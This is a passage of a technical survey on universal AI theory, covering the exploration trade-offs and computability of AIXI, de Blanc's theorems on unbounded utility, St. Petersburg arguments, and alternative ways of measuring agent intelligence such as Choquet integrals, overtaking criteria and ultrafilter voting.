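Exploring enough to be asymptotically optimal can also sacrifice a lot of reward. Leike and colleagues give the example of a row of machines where the first always gives a reward of 1 − ε, one of the n others always gives 1, and the rest give nothing. With n = 100, ε = 0.04 and γ = 0.95, a Bayes-optimal agent plays the first machine forever and gets 0.04 less per cycle than it would from the best machine. An agent that guesses at random tries about 50 bad machines on average before it finds the best one. Even if it plays each only once, it needs about 1,250 cycles to make up the loss.

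*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) uses a simpler kind of random exploration. Its agent, AIQI, predicts the discounted reward over the next H cycles for each possible action, without modelling the environment. It usually chooses the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. *A Model-Free Universal AI* proves that, for any ε above 0, the gap eventually stays at or below ε with probability 1 under suitable settings. The impossibility result for strong optimality doesn't apply, because AIQI randomises. The proof assumes geometric discounting and that AIQI's hypotheses include a correct description of the rewards its own behaviour will bring.

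AIQI keeps H fixed. This works for discounts that shrink geometrically or faster, since their horizons are bounded. Under quadratic discounting, H would have to grow in proportion to the agent's age.

Exploring by random single actions also works poorly when the horizon grows. If an agent with two possible actions acts at random 10% of the time, it has a chance of about 1 in 10 trillion of making ten particular unplanned choices in a row. This chance stays the same as the agent ages, so an agent that runs forever will make them again and again. But if the required sequence gets longer in proportion to the agent's age, the chance shrinks so fast that the agent will almost surely complete only finitely many such sequences.

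### What a program can approximate

Computing AIXI's best action is difficult for any horizon. With two actions and two possible responses per cycle, a direct search has to consider four times as many futures for each extra cycle it looks ahead. That is about 268 million futures for 14 cycles and more than 10^54 for 90. AIXI is also incomputable, even with unlimited running time, because its universal mixture includes programs that may never produce their next output.

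Incomputable quantities can still differ in how closely a program can approach them:

- **Computable:** a program can calculate the number to any requested accuracy and then stop.
- **Lower semicomputable:** a program can produce estimates that only increase and approach the number, but it can't in general tell how far it still has to go.
- **Limit computable:** a program can produce estimates that eventually approach the number, but they may go up and down along the way. If the answer is an action, the program's guess eventually stops changing, but nobody can tell when it has changed for the last time.

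The halting problem is limit computable. A program can first output the answer that another program never stops, then run that program and change the answer if it stops. The answer changes at most once, but it may still change as long as the other program keeps running.

Leike and Hutter argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a model of a perfect agent should at least be limit computable, since otherwise no ordinary program can approximate it and it can't guide practical research. They find two obstacles to limit computability.

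The first is ties, where two actions have exactly the same value. A program's estimates of both values may converge while their order keeps changing, so the program never settles on an action. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose value is within ε of the best. The agent then only has to compare rounded values, and its choice can settle. They add that ε can shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

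The second obstacle arises when the horizon is infinite and the environment may end. Hutter's original definition of infinite-horizon value, which Leike and Hutter call iterative, counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends. Another gives a reward of 0.01 and no reward after that, but the environment continues forever. Under this definition, the first action has a value of zero, so the agent chooses the second.

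The iterative definition also makes the value harder to compute. As a program looks further ahead, it may have to remove rewards it has already counted because the history containing them ends. Under a recursive definition, the agent keeps every reward it receives before the environment ends. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can then only add to the expected total, so a program can approach that total from below. It can also approach the probability of the history so far and the discount tail from below, and dividing the total by both gives a limit-computable value.

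The table gives Leike and Hutter's upper bounds on the difficulty of finding a policy. "One level higher" means that a program could approach the answer in the limit only if it had access to a list of which ordinary programs halt. "Two levels higher" means that it would also need a list of which programs with access to the first list halt.

| Agent and horizon | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
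|---|---|---|
| AIμ, finite or infinite | Limit computable | Computable |
| AIXI, finite | One level higher | Limit computable |
| AIXI, infinite, iterative value | Two levels higher | One level higher |
| AIXI, infinite, recursive value | One level higher | Limit computable |

In the finite rows for AIXI, the lifetime m is an input. If m were fixed, only finitely many histories would matter, and a program could in principle store a table of the best action after each one. The difficulty is finding the right table for every m.

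Leike and Hutter prove that, for some universal machines, AIXI isn't limit computable under the iterative definition with an infinite horizon. This holds even for policies within a small ε of optimal. Under the recursive definition, they prove only that exactly optimal AIXI isn't computable, which leaves open whether it is limit computable.

The proof that AIXI isn't computable starts by assuming that a program could calculate its actions. A computable environment could then run that program and give a reward of 0 until AIXI took an action other than the one calculated, and 1 forever after. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its current behaviour. Eventually, even the small prior weight it gave this environment would make deviating worthwhile, contradicting the assumption. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar environment to show that no computable deterministic policy is weakly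 asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Leike's thesis, however, gives a weakly asymptotically optimal agent that is limit computable.

### Did computability favour a finite horizon?

In an online discussion, one commenter supposed that Legg and Hutter chose a fixed horizon over exponential discounting so that each predictor program would need to run for only a finite time. Otherwise, the commenter thought, AIXI would be "doubly uncomputable". In a later comment elsewhere, someone objected to the claim that AIXI only works with a finite horizon, and said that an infinite horizon probably doesn't make AIXI any less computable because the universal mixture already makes it uncomputable.

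Leike and Hutter's results partly support both comments. An infinite horizon raises the upper bound by one level under the original iterative definition, but not under the recursive one.

The first comment is less convincing as an account of why Legg and Hutter made their choice. Their measure has no fixed horizon, and the reasons they gave for rejecting geometric discounting were its fixed time scale and free parameter, not computability. A finite horizon also wouldn't ensure that each program runs for a finite time, because a program in the mixture can run forever without producing its next output.

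With a summable discount, an agent can also get within ε of the best value by looking only finitely far ahead. If the environment is known and computable, a program can stop at the cycle beyond which the remaining weight is negligible. AIμ is therefore computable to within ε even with an infinite horizon, provided the program is given that cycle or can compute it.

### Which results cover the universal discount?

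Hutter's preferred discount, the universal discount 2^(−K(k)), is lower semicomputable but not computable. A program can't determine how much of the discount's weight lies beyond a given cycle, because it may not yet have found the short descriptions of some later cycle numbers. Therefore, only some of these results apply to the universal discount.

| Result | Requirement on the discount | Does 2^(−K(k)) qualify? |
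|---|---|---|
| The random guesser is asymptotically optimal in mean | Summable | Yes |
| The random guesser has sublinear regret in recoverable environments | Positive, never increasing, horizon grows more slowly than age | No |
| AIμ is computable to within ε | Computable | No |
| Recursive AIXI is limit computable to within ε | Lower semicomputable | Yes |

This discount fails the regret conditions in two ways: its weights sometimes rise, and its horizon repeatedly exceeds any fixed multiple of the agent's age. The random guesser would also need to know this horizon to decide how long to follow each guess, and no program can compute it.

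## What happens if rewards or utilities have no upper limit?

A summable discount keeps an agent's expected total reward finite as long as no reward can exceed a fixed maximum. Without that maximum, an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment can't use expected reward to choose between policies, because every policy's expected total is infinite or undefined. Peter de Blanc proved this in two papers. Small rewards that continue forever without a discount can also make policies tie at infinity, but when rewards have no maximum, one very large reward per environment is enough to cause the problem.

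### Two theorems

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) considers an agent that makes a single choice. The environment is an unknown function that turns one whole number into another. The agent knows the outputs for a finite number of inputs, chooses a new input, and gets a utility that depends on the output. If the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every new input fails to converge, whereas a bounded utility function always gives finite expected utilities.

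In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) extends the result to agents like AIXI that act in cycles. A utility function replaces the sum of rewards, as in the version of AIXI that Wyeth and Hutter developed, and assigns a number to the whole endless sequence of perceptions. De Blanc makes four assumptions:

- Every computable environment has a positive prior probability.
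- A program can calculate a positive lower bound on that probability from the environment's number in a list of all programs.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read the beginning of some sequences and guarantee a minimum utility whatever follows, and there is no limit to how high these guarantees can go.

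Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined.

The universal prior satisfies the first two assumptions even though no program can compute K, because it gives environment number i a weight of at least some constant times 1/i². De Blanc's example of a suitable prior has weights proportional to 2^(−i), which shrink much faster.

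Discounting doesn't prevent the problem, because a discounted sum of rewards can satisfy the last assumption. Suppose rewards can be any whole number from 0 upwards and the discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A reward of m × 2^k in cycle k then guarantees a discounted total of at least m.

The last assumption excludes some cases. If only finitely many perceptions are possible in each cycle, every fully computable utility function is bounded. A program that computes utility to within 1 stops reading after finitely many perceptions, and finitely many such beginnings cover all possible histories, so utility can't exceed the program's largest output by more than 1. The theorem therefore applies to utilities that depend on numbers of any size, or to utilities that a program can only bound from below. An agent's lifespan is an example of the second kind, because a program can count the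 cycles survived so far but can't calculate the total while the agent is still alive.

### How the proof works

The proof starts with a function that grows extremely fast. With all programs numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, B(n) is the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs before stopping. If program 1 outputs 3, program 2 never stops, and programs 3, 4 and 5 output 0, 12 and 7, then B(1) to B(5) are 3, 3, 3, 12 and 12.

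For every computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) infinitely often. Suppose it did so only finitely many times. Then for some large enough constant c, the computable function f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. But by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can use its own number in its calculations, so some program, number m, outputs f(m) + c. B(m) is at least as large as that output, which is a contradiction.

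De Blanc then builds an environment for each program n. The environment runs the program and waits for its output, then searches for a sequence of perceptions that guarantees at least as much utility as that output. It shows this sequence to the agent whatever the agent does. The search always succeeds because the utility that such sequences can guarantee has no upper limit. Any program that stops therefore leads to a computable environment, whose number can be computed from n.

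The prior's lower bounds are computable too, and so is q(n), the reciprocal of the smallest lower bound for the environments built from programs 1 to n. Because q is computable, B(n) is at least q(n) for infinitely many n.

For each such n, one of the first n programs outputs B(n). The environment built from it gives a utility of at least B(n), and its probability is at least 1/q(n). Its contribution to expected utility is therefore at least

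B(n) × 1/q(n) ≥ 1

B(n) has no upper limit, so infinitely many different environments contribute at least 1 each, and their contributions add up to infinity. If utilities are never negative, every policy has infinite expected utility. If they can be negative, the contributions of other environments may add up to negative infinity, which leaves the expected utility undefined.

The recursion theorem also allows a shortcut in which an environment computes its own number, calculates the prior's lower bound on its probability, and gives a utility equal to that bound's reciprocal. Making the prior shrink faster doesn't help, because the environments can do the same with the new lower bounds. Under a prior with weights of 2^(−i), environment number 1,000 would need to give a utility of about 2^1000, which has 302 digits but a very short description.

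Comparing only the differences between policies, and ignoring the infinite amount they all share, doesn't work either. Each environment in the proof has a variant that gives the large utility only if the agent's next action is "left", and another that gives it only if the action is "right". The difference between a policy that goes left and one that goes right then contains infinitely many terms of at least 1 and infinitely many of at most −1.

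### Why evidence doesn't help

The second theorem holds after any finite history, as long as utility is still computably unbounded given that history, so the agent can't use past experience to rule out enormous utilities in its environment. De Blanc builds environments that first reproduce everything the agent has perceived and then give the large utility.

Such an environment predicts the agent's past perceptions with certainty, so learning about them can't reduce its probability. If the agent initially gave its history a probability of one in a million, Bayes' rule makes each of these environments a million times more likely. An environment that reproduces a long history starts with a lower weight because it takes more bits to describe, but the history adds only a fixed number of bits, so the reduction is limited. The proof allows for this because the lower bounds on these weights are still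 computable.

A million uneventful cycles may therefore make a huge reward in the next cycle very unlikely, but the possible rewards grow faster than their probabilities shrink. If utility were bounded, the same environments would still be possible, but their combined effect on the agent's choice could be small.

### One ceiling or many

Every environment in the proof gives a finite utility, so requiring each environment to have its own finite upper limit would not exclude any of them. As with Υ, the expected total is guaranteed to be finite only if the same upper limit applies to all environments.

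It might seem reasonable to let the ceiling increase slowly with the environment's complexity. An environment that takes 30 bits to describe could give a total of 30, and one that takes 1,000 bits could give 1,000. A result by Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, shows that even this is too much. Over all finite strings s of zeros and ones,

Σ K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) = ∞

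This also applies to environments. For each string s, an environment can display s and give a total reward of K(s), the length of the shortest program for s. Describing this environment takes about K(s) bits, so its weight is about 2^(−K(s)).

Like the weights of the universal discount, the weights 2^(−K(s)) are, up to a constant factor, the largest summable ones that a program can approximate from below. If the sum above were finite, multiplying each weight by K(s) would give another summable set that a program can approximate from below. K(s) would then have to stay below some constant, but it has no upper bound. Tadaki proves that the sum is also infinite when the multiplier is a slower-growing function of K(s), such as its logarithm. The expected total is therefore infinite if the ceiling rises without limit at any computable rate, however slowly.

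### Rewards that grow with time

Rewards can grow without limit if their maximum depends only on the cycle. Let b_k be the largest reward that any environment may give in cycle k. If rewards are never negative, the discounted total in every environment is at most

γ_1 b_1 + γ_2 b_2 + γ_3 b_3 + …

If this sum is finite, it is a ceiling that holds in every environment. For b_k = k and geometric discounting with γ = 0.95, it equals γ/(1 − γ)² = 0.95/0.0025 = 380. Under quadratic discounting, the same b_k gives the sum of k/(k(k + 1)), which is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … and grows without limit.

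| Largest reward in cycle k | Geometric, γ = 0.95 | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 1 |
| √k | about 76 | about 1.86 |
| k | 380 | No limit |
| k² | 14,820 | No limit |
| 1.06^k | No limit | No limit |

A more far-sighted discount allows less growth. Hutter's universal discount, 2^(−K(k)), allows almost none, because the sum is infinite for any computable b_k that grows without limit. The argument is the same as for ceilings.

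Allowing rewards to grow in this way is equivalent to changing the discount. Any permitted reward is b_k times a number between 0 and 1, so the agent acts as though its rewards were bounded by 1 and its discount weights were γ_k b_k. With b_k = k and γ = 0.95, these weights start at 0.95, 1.805 and 2.572 and rise until cycle 19. The effective horizon at cycle 1 increases from 14 cycles to 33, so growing rewards can make an agent more far-sighted. Its total utility is still bounded.

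### Four ways to avoid the theorem

De Blanc suggests four changes that would avoid the theorem. One is to let utility depend on the world itself instead of the agent's perceptions. He calls the assumption that utility depends on perceptions perhaps the most questionable in the paper, and compares it to caring about how one perceives one's family and not about the family itself. The proof does not apply without this assumption, but de Blanc notes that the proof may generalise to other utility functions.

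Expected utility also fails to converge for many utility functions that depend on the state of the world rather than on what the agent observes. Suppose utility is the number of happy people in the world. For each number that a program outputs, there is a computable world with that many happy people, so the expected number is again infinite. The agent's observations do even less to prevent this here, because most of those people could live where the agent never sees them.

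Another option is a utility function that isn't computable. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception sequence. This is unbounded, but no program can guarantee arbitrarily high values, so the theorem doesn't apply. He states that the expected utility of any policy is then finite.

That holds for his example prior, at least for computable policies. A computable policy in environment number i produces a sequence whose complexity is at most about 2 log₂ i plus a constant, and the sum of 2^(−i) × 2 log₂ i is finite. It doesn't hold for the universal prior. The environments that display a string s followed by endless zeros have weights of about 2^(−K(s)) and utilities of about K(s), so the total is infinite by Tadaki's result.

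Some unbounded utilities converge under the universal prior, but they have to grow more slowly than any computable function of complexity, so they could hardly express an ordinary goal. For example, someone might want to live as long as possible. The theorem rules out a utility that increases without limit with the number of years they live, because years can be counted.

The agent could also consider fewer environments. Legg and Hutter's measure excludes every environment whose total reward can exceed 1. Excluding complicated or slow environments would not be enough, because a reward of 2^n takes only about n steps to write down and has a short description for every n.

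A related idea is to keep all environments but give those with large utilities less weight. In the discussion of a post on unbounded utility, one commenter calls this a "leverage penalty" and notes that a preference for simple hypotheses doesn't provide it. For example, one could divide the weight of each environment by 1 + c_μ, where c_μ is the most utility it can give. Its contribution to expected utility would then be

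(weight/(1 + c_μ)) × utility = weight × (utility/(1 + c_μ))

The right-hand side is what the environment would contribute if it kept its old weight and its utility were scaled down to less than 1. The agent therefore makes the same choices as one with bounded utility, but has different beliefs. If an environment could give a utility of 10^100, overcoming the penalty alone would take about 332 extra bits of evidence, as much as correctly predicting 332 coin tosses.

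One participant in the same discussion objects that such a penalty might be appropriate for the hypothesis that one's own decision has an enormous impact, but not for the hypothesis that the universe is enormous. If one decision could affect a vast number of people, that many people could also exist and make ordinary decisions.

De Blanc calls bounded utility perhaps the simplest of his four approaches, and it is the only one that guarantees by itself that expected utility converges. As with Legg and Hutter's bound on total reward, the drawback is that further gains eventually count for almost nothing when the agent chooses between gambles.

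### Unbounded utility without the universal prior

Other arguments against unbounded utility don't depend on the universal prior. Most of them start from the St. Petersburg gamble. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the gamble pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The first heads comes on toss n with probability 1/2^n and pays $2^n, so each possible payment adds $1 to the expected value. The expected value is therefore infinite, even though every possible payment is finite.

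*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) describes a person called Lin, who values every dollar equally and holds a ticket for this gamble. A stranger offers to swap it for a ticket to a separate St. Petersburg gamble and add $100. Lin spends $50 on travel to make the swap. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has paid only $16. Her own unresolved ticket is worth more to her than $116, or any other finite amount, so she keeps it. She would have refused whatever the stranger's ticket had paid, so she was certain to waste the $50.

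Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle says that if a question has finitely or countably many possible answers, and a person would prefer option B to option A whichever answer she learned, she must prefer B before learning the answer. If Lin learned what either her own ticket or the stranger's paid, she would prefer the other, unresolved ticket, whatever the amount. The principle therefore requires her to prefer each ticket to the other.

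Many decision theorists accept this principle for finitely many answers, partly because people who violate it can be led into plans that are certain to turn out worse than an available alternative. Russell and Isaacs argue that this reason applies equally to infinitely many answers. One reply is that Lin chooses rationally at each moment, and rationality doesn't require her choices to fit together over time. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would undermine the finite principle too.

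Their conclusion is slightly weaker than a requirement of bounded utility. Preferences can satisfy the principle even if some outcomes are infinitely better than others. For example, a person might prefer any increase in the chance of visiting an aquarium, however small, to any increase in the chance of visiting a park. Lists of bounded numbers can represent such preferences if the most important numbers are compared first. The principle does exclude an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the last.

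Paul Christiano (2022), in *impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, derives a contradiction without assuming that a utility function exists. Let X_0 be a baseline outcome, and let X_1, X_2, X_4, X_8, … be outcomes that are each more than twice as good as the one before. This means that an even chance of X_2 or X_0 is better than X_1 for certain, an even chance of X_4 or X_0 is better than X_2 for certain, and so on. Now take the lottery

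L = ½ X_0 + ¼ X_1 + ⅛ X_2 + 1/16 X_4 + …

where each fraction is the probability of the outcome after it. The same probabilities can be grouped differently:

L = ½ (½ X_0 + ½ X_1) + ¼ (½ X_0 + ½ X_2) + ⅛ (½ X_0 + ½ X_4) + …

Each bracket in the second line is better than the corresponding outcome in the first. If improving every part of a lottery improves the whole, then L is better than itself.

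Christiano shows that the problem is worse when outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. Suppose a lottery pays 1, −3, 9, −27, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …. The payments contribute 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875, … to the expected value. Pairing these terms from the start makes every pair negative, but leaving the first term on its own and pairing the rest makes every group positive. The lottery is therefore both a mixture of parts that are all worse than nothing and a mixture of parts that are all better than nothing.

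### Replies to these arguments

A commenter on Christiano's post argues that unbounded utilities cause no trouble if the agent may only hold beliefs that make extreme outcomes unlikely enough for expected utility to converge. The agent could still combine any finite number of such beliefs, but not always infinitely many. The same commenter points out that this restriction doesn't help with the universal prior if utility is computable and unbounded. A program can pick a target utility at random and search for an outcome that reaches it, so the prior already includes a St. Petersburg gamble, which AIXI would face in every cycle even if nobody offered it one.

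The forum post *Utility need not be bounded* makes a similar reply to an argument based on the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply bounded utility. It revises the axioms to allow unbounded utility and gambles like St. Petersburg, but excludes gambles whose payments swing between ever larger gains and losses. A critic objects that some people give the excluded gambles a positive probability and have preferences about them. The author answers that those preferences can't satisfy Savage's axioms either.

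The post also discusses the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, in which utility can be unbounded but no available prospect can have infinite utility. This is possible because the theory takes the available gambles as given instead of letting people construct them at will. An agent with the universal prior can't use this solution, since its beliefs already include the gambles that cause the problem.

Other approaches allow infinite expected values but distinguish between them. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) values the St. Petersburg gamble at log₂(ω), where ω is an infinite number, and values a one-half chance of playing it at half that. This separates gambles that would otherwise tie, but it violates the continuity axiom of standard expected utility theory. Russell and Isaacs object more generally to assigning the gamble any value. If some outcome were worth more than every finite amount, having it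 for certain would be better than the gamble, because the gamble always yields a finite amount.

Christiano thinks the easiest solution is to reject unbounded utility, but notes that people may not be able to choose their preferences. He suggests that someone committed to unbounded utility should perhaps stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty. In a later addition to the post, he is more sympathetic to giving up the rule that improving every part of a lottery improves the whole.

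The philosopher Vann McGee has argued against both unbounded and bounded utility. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines his proof that, under reasonable assumptions about its beliefs, an agent with unbounded utility will accept a combination of bets that is certain to lose. Russell and Isaacs quote his objection to bounded utility, which is that there must be some future date so distant that a person should give up a thousand years of happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today.

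Russell and Isaacs find this implausible too, and admit that they aren't sure what to think. McGee's argument assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility whatever else happens. A bounded utility function doesn't have to work this way, but a summable discount on bounded rewards does, because each reward adds separately to the total. At cycle 1, an agent with γ = 0.95 would choose an immediate extra reward of 0.01 over the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle from 150 onwards. An agent with quadratic discounting would make the same choice if the maximum rewards started at cycle 201.

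## Can agents be compared without a bounded reward sum?

Legg and Hutter keep their measure finite by bounding the reward sum, but other researchers have changed the measure. Some replace the sum with a more general utility function or allow negative rewards, while others rank agents without scoring them. Most of these constructions still need a bound, though not always in the same part of the definition.

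### Utility functions on whole histories

Wyeth and Hutter let AIXI maximise the expected value of any continuous utility function. The function assigns a non-negative number to each whole history, so the environment doesn't need to send rewards.

"Continuous" means roughly that the distant future matters less and less. For any endless history, the utilities of all histories that begin with the same n cycles must approach its utility as n grows.

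A discounted sum of bounded rewards has this property. If two histories share their first n cycles and every reward lies between 0 and 1, their discounted totals differ by at most the discount tail Γ_{n+1}, which shrinks to zero as n grows.

Continuity also allows goals that don't add up in this way. For example, an agent might want to see exactly one red light in its first ten cycles, which no fixed reward per red light can express. But the goal of eventually seeing a red light is not continuous. A history that never includes a red light has a utility of 0, yet after any number of cycles without one, a red light could still appear and make the utility 1. Long-run average reward isn't continuous either, since it doesn't depend on the first n cycles, however large n is.

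If the utility function isn't continuous, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with Hutter's earlier game, in which the agent can collect a single undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t in cycle t, so it can always get more by waiting one more cycle. Waiting forever has a utility of 0, while histories that begin with a long wait can have utilities close to 1. If waiting forever had a utility of 1 instead, the function would be continuous, and waiting forever would be the best policy.

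### Continuity implies a bound

In Wyeth and Hutter's setting, continuity implies that utility has an upper limit, even though they don't require one. Each cycle has finitely many possible actions and percepts, so if utility had no upper limit, at least one possible first cycle would have continuations with arbitrarily high utility. After that first cycle, the same would be true of at least one possible second cycle, and so on. These cycles would form an infinite history in which every cycle can be followed by continuations with arbitrarily high utility. But that history has some finite utility, say 7, and continuity requires all continuations to have utility close to 7 after enough cycles, which is a contradiction.

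A similar argument shows that every continuous utility function has a horizon. For any margin ε, there is a number n such that the first n cycles determine the utility to within ε. For a discounted sum, n is the number of cycles that hold all but ε of the weight. The construction therefore drops the sum of rewards but keeps a bounded utility and a finite effective horizon.

The bound depends on having finitely many percepts. If the first reward could be any whole number, a utility equal to that reward would be continuous and unbounded, and de Blanc's theorem would apply.

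If the agent can die, the utility function must also assign numbers to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter extend the condition so that the utilities of both finite and endless histories must approach the utility of a given endless history as they share a longer beginning with it. The argument for a bound still works, because stopping adds only one more possibility at each point. Under this condition, an agent can't value every extra cycle of life equally, because the utilities 1, 2, 3 and so on don't approach any finite utility for living forever. It could value a life of n cycles at 1 − 2^(−n) and an endless life at 1.

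### Expected utility when some probability is missing

AIXI's mixture of environments can leave some probability unassigned. To calculate an expected utility without treating this as a chance of death, Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, named after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For a utility u that is never negative, it is

∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, taken over all levels b from 0 upwards

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that utility is at least b. If no probability is missing, this equals the ordinary expected value.

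Suppose the agent gives probability 1/2 to a utility of 1 and probability 1/4 to a utility of 1/2, and leaves the remaining 1/4 unassigned. Suppose also that the lowest possible utility is 1/5. Utility is then certain to reach 1/5, has a probability of 3/4 of reaching any level between 1/5 and 1/2, and has a probability of 1/2 of reaching any higher level up to 1. The integral is

1/5 × 1 + 3/10 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.675

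Assigning the missing quarter of the probability to the worst outcome produces the same result. In general, the Choquet integral of a bounded utility is the lowest expected utility across all ways of assigning the missing probability. If the missing quarter meant death, with a utility of 0, the result would be 0.625.

Adding the same number to every utility changes every Choquet value by the same amount, so it can't change which policy is best. In the perilous environment, subtracting 3 from every reward reverses the agent's preference if missing probability means death, but not if the agent uses the Choquet integral.

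Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function and the probabilities of histories from below, it can do the same for the Choquet value of a policy and for the highest value any policy can reach. The program can start from the worst case, so further computation can only raise its estimate. If missing probability is treated as death, approximation from below can fail when rewards are negative, because counting later rewards may lower the total.

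Wyeth and Hutter note that their result doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's method for approximating AIXI, because that method needs only limit computability. They say the result can help show convergence for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on program length and running time.

### Rewards and punishments

In *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, Samuel Alexander and Hutter extend Υ to negative rewards. Each reward comes from a finite set of rational numbers between −1 and 1. The measure includes every computable environment μ that meets this condition:

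for every agent π, V^π_μ exists and −1 ≤ V^π_μ ≤ 1

Here V^π_μ is the limit of the expected total reward over the first n cycles as n goes to infinity. Every term in the sum over environments then lies between −2^(−K(μ)) and 2^(−K(μ)), so the sum converges and every score lies between −1 and 1.

This condition limits the expected total reward, whereas Legg and Hutter limit the actual total in every history. For example, an environment can give a reward of 1 with probability 2^(−k) in cycle k, so the expected total is 1 although the actual total can be higher. This removes the earlier difficulty that, with a finite set of possible rewards, a reward-summable environment can give only a limited number of positive rewards.

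But an expected total can also be misleading. Suppose that in each cycle the agent can either pass, for a reward of 0, or play, for a reward of 1 or −1 decided by a fair coin toss. The environment meets the condition, because every agent's expected total is 0 after any number of cycles. Consider an agent that plays until its total reaches 1 and then always passes. With probability 1, it eventually stops with a total of 1, yet its value in this environment is 0. After 100 cycles, it has a 92% chance of having stopped with a total of 1, but in the other 8% of cases its total averages −11.6. However long the game lasts, these rare, large losses cancel the gains in the expected total. With non-negative rewards, the limit of the expected totals always equals the expected value of the final total.

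Alexander and Hutter use negative rewards to give a score of 0 a clear meaning. Each environment has a mirror image with the signs of its rewards reversed, which also meets the condition. Alexander and Hutter show how to build a universal machine that gives both versions the same complexity, by adding an initial bit to each program that determines whether the rewards are reversed. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores exactly 0, because its rewards in each environment and in the mirror image cancel out.

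On other machines, such an agent's score needn't be 0. A machine can make every score positive by putting most of the weight on an environment where every agent receives a total reward of 1.

If an agent is altered so that it mistakes punishments for rewards, its score on a symmetric machine becomes the negative of the original. Alexander and Hutter suggest that one might prefer the absolute value of the score, because an agent that reliably collects punishments would be just as useful if someone reversed its rewards. They regard both scores as equally valid, with the signed score measuring performance and the absolute value measuring the ability to push rewards consistently in either direction.

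### Comparing running totals

Two agents can be compared even if both have infinite total reward. Let D_m be policy π's expected total reward after m cycles minus policy ρ's. Then π can be said to do better if D_m eventually stays above some fixed positive number. Economists call a similar rule for endless streams of payoffs the overtaking criterion.

By this rule, the slow explorer B ranks above agent A, because B's lead keeps growing after cycle 640. The rule can also distinguish agents whose long-run averages are equal. For example, if pressing a button starts a steady reward of 1 per cycle, an agent that presses it one cycle earlier than another gains a permanent lead of 1.

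To compare agents across all computable environments with rewards between 0 and 1, one can add up the differences:

S_m = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) D_m(μ)

This sum is finite for every m, because each difference lies between −m and m. If S_m eventually stays above some fixed positive number, π ranks above ρ. The method requires a bound on each reward, but no discount and no limit on total reward. The ranking is also transitive. If π ranks above ρ and ρ ranks above a third policy, adding the two sums shows that π also ranks above the third.

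However, some pairs of agents cannot be ranked, because the lead can keep changing, as in the earlier choice between left and right. There may also be no best agent, as in the game with a reward of 1 − 1/t.

The comparison also depends on the order of the rewards. An agent that earns 1 in every second cycle stays ahead of one that earns 1 in every third cycle. After 600 cycles, their totals are 300 and 200. But both receive infinitely many rewards of 1, and rearranging the cycles could put the second agent ahead.

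### Letting environments vote

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* compares two deterministic agents by letting deterministic environments vote on which is more intelligent. Each environment votes for the agent that earns the higher total reward in it, or for a tie if the totals are equal. The total in each environment must converge for every agent, but the totals need no common bound across environments. Environment n could give a total of 2^n, for example, because the method never adds totals from different environments.

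Majority voting can go in circles. Suppose three agents, P, Q and R, have these rankings in an endless list of environments:

| Environments | Highest total | Middle | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 7, … | P | Q | R |
| 2, 5, 8, … | Q | R | P |
| 3, 6, 9, … | R | P | Q |

P beats Q in two thirds of the environments, Q beats R in two thirds, and R beats P in two thirds. Alexander avoids such cycles with an ultrafilter, which specifies for every possible group of voters whether that group wins. It follows four rules:

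- The empty group doesn't win.
- Any group that contains a winning group also wins.
- The voters that two winning groups have in common also form a winning group.
- For every group, either it or the group of all other voters wins.

These rules imply that exactly one row of the table is a winning group. If it is the second row, the ranking is Q, then R, then P. The rules also make the ranking transitive in general.

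Kenneth Arrow proved that with finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any voting rule that meets certain reasonable conditions gives one voter complete control. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann showed in 1972 that with infinitely many voters, a rule can meet the same conditions without giving one voter complete control if it uses a free ultrafilter, under which no single voter is a winning group.

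The size of a victory doesn't affect the ranking. Alexander notes that earning 10,000 more in an environment counts the same as earning 0.00001 more. He defends this by pointing out that every environment has otherwise identical versions with all rewards multiplied by 10,000 or by 0.00001. Because size doesn't count, the method needs no common ceiling on rewards. But it only ranks agents, so it can't show whether one agent is slightly better than another or far better.

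The choice of ultrafilter is also arbitrary, because nothing about the three agents determines which row of the table should win. Free ultrafilters provably exist, but nobody can construct an explicit example. One can therefore determine a ranking only when all free ultrafilters agree, as when one agent wins in all but finitely many environments.

Alexander criticises Υ for depending almost entirely on environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits, although nearly all environments are more complex. Comparing agents with a free ultrafilter has the opposite problem. No finite group of environments can decide how two agents compare, so an agent could fail in every environment of at most 100 bits and still rank first.

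Alexander suggests that the ultrafilter can also replace an explicit discount, for example by favouring environments whose rewards shrink exponentially. The formula then contains no time preference, but whoever chooses the ultrafilter still has to choose one.

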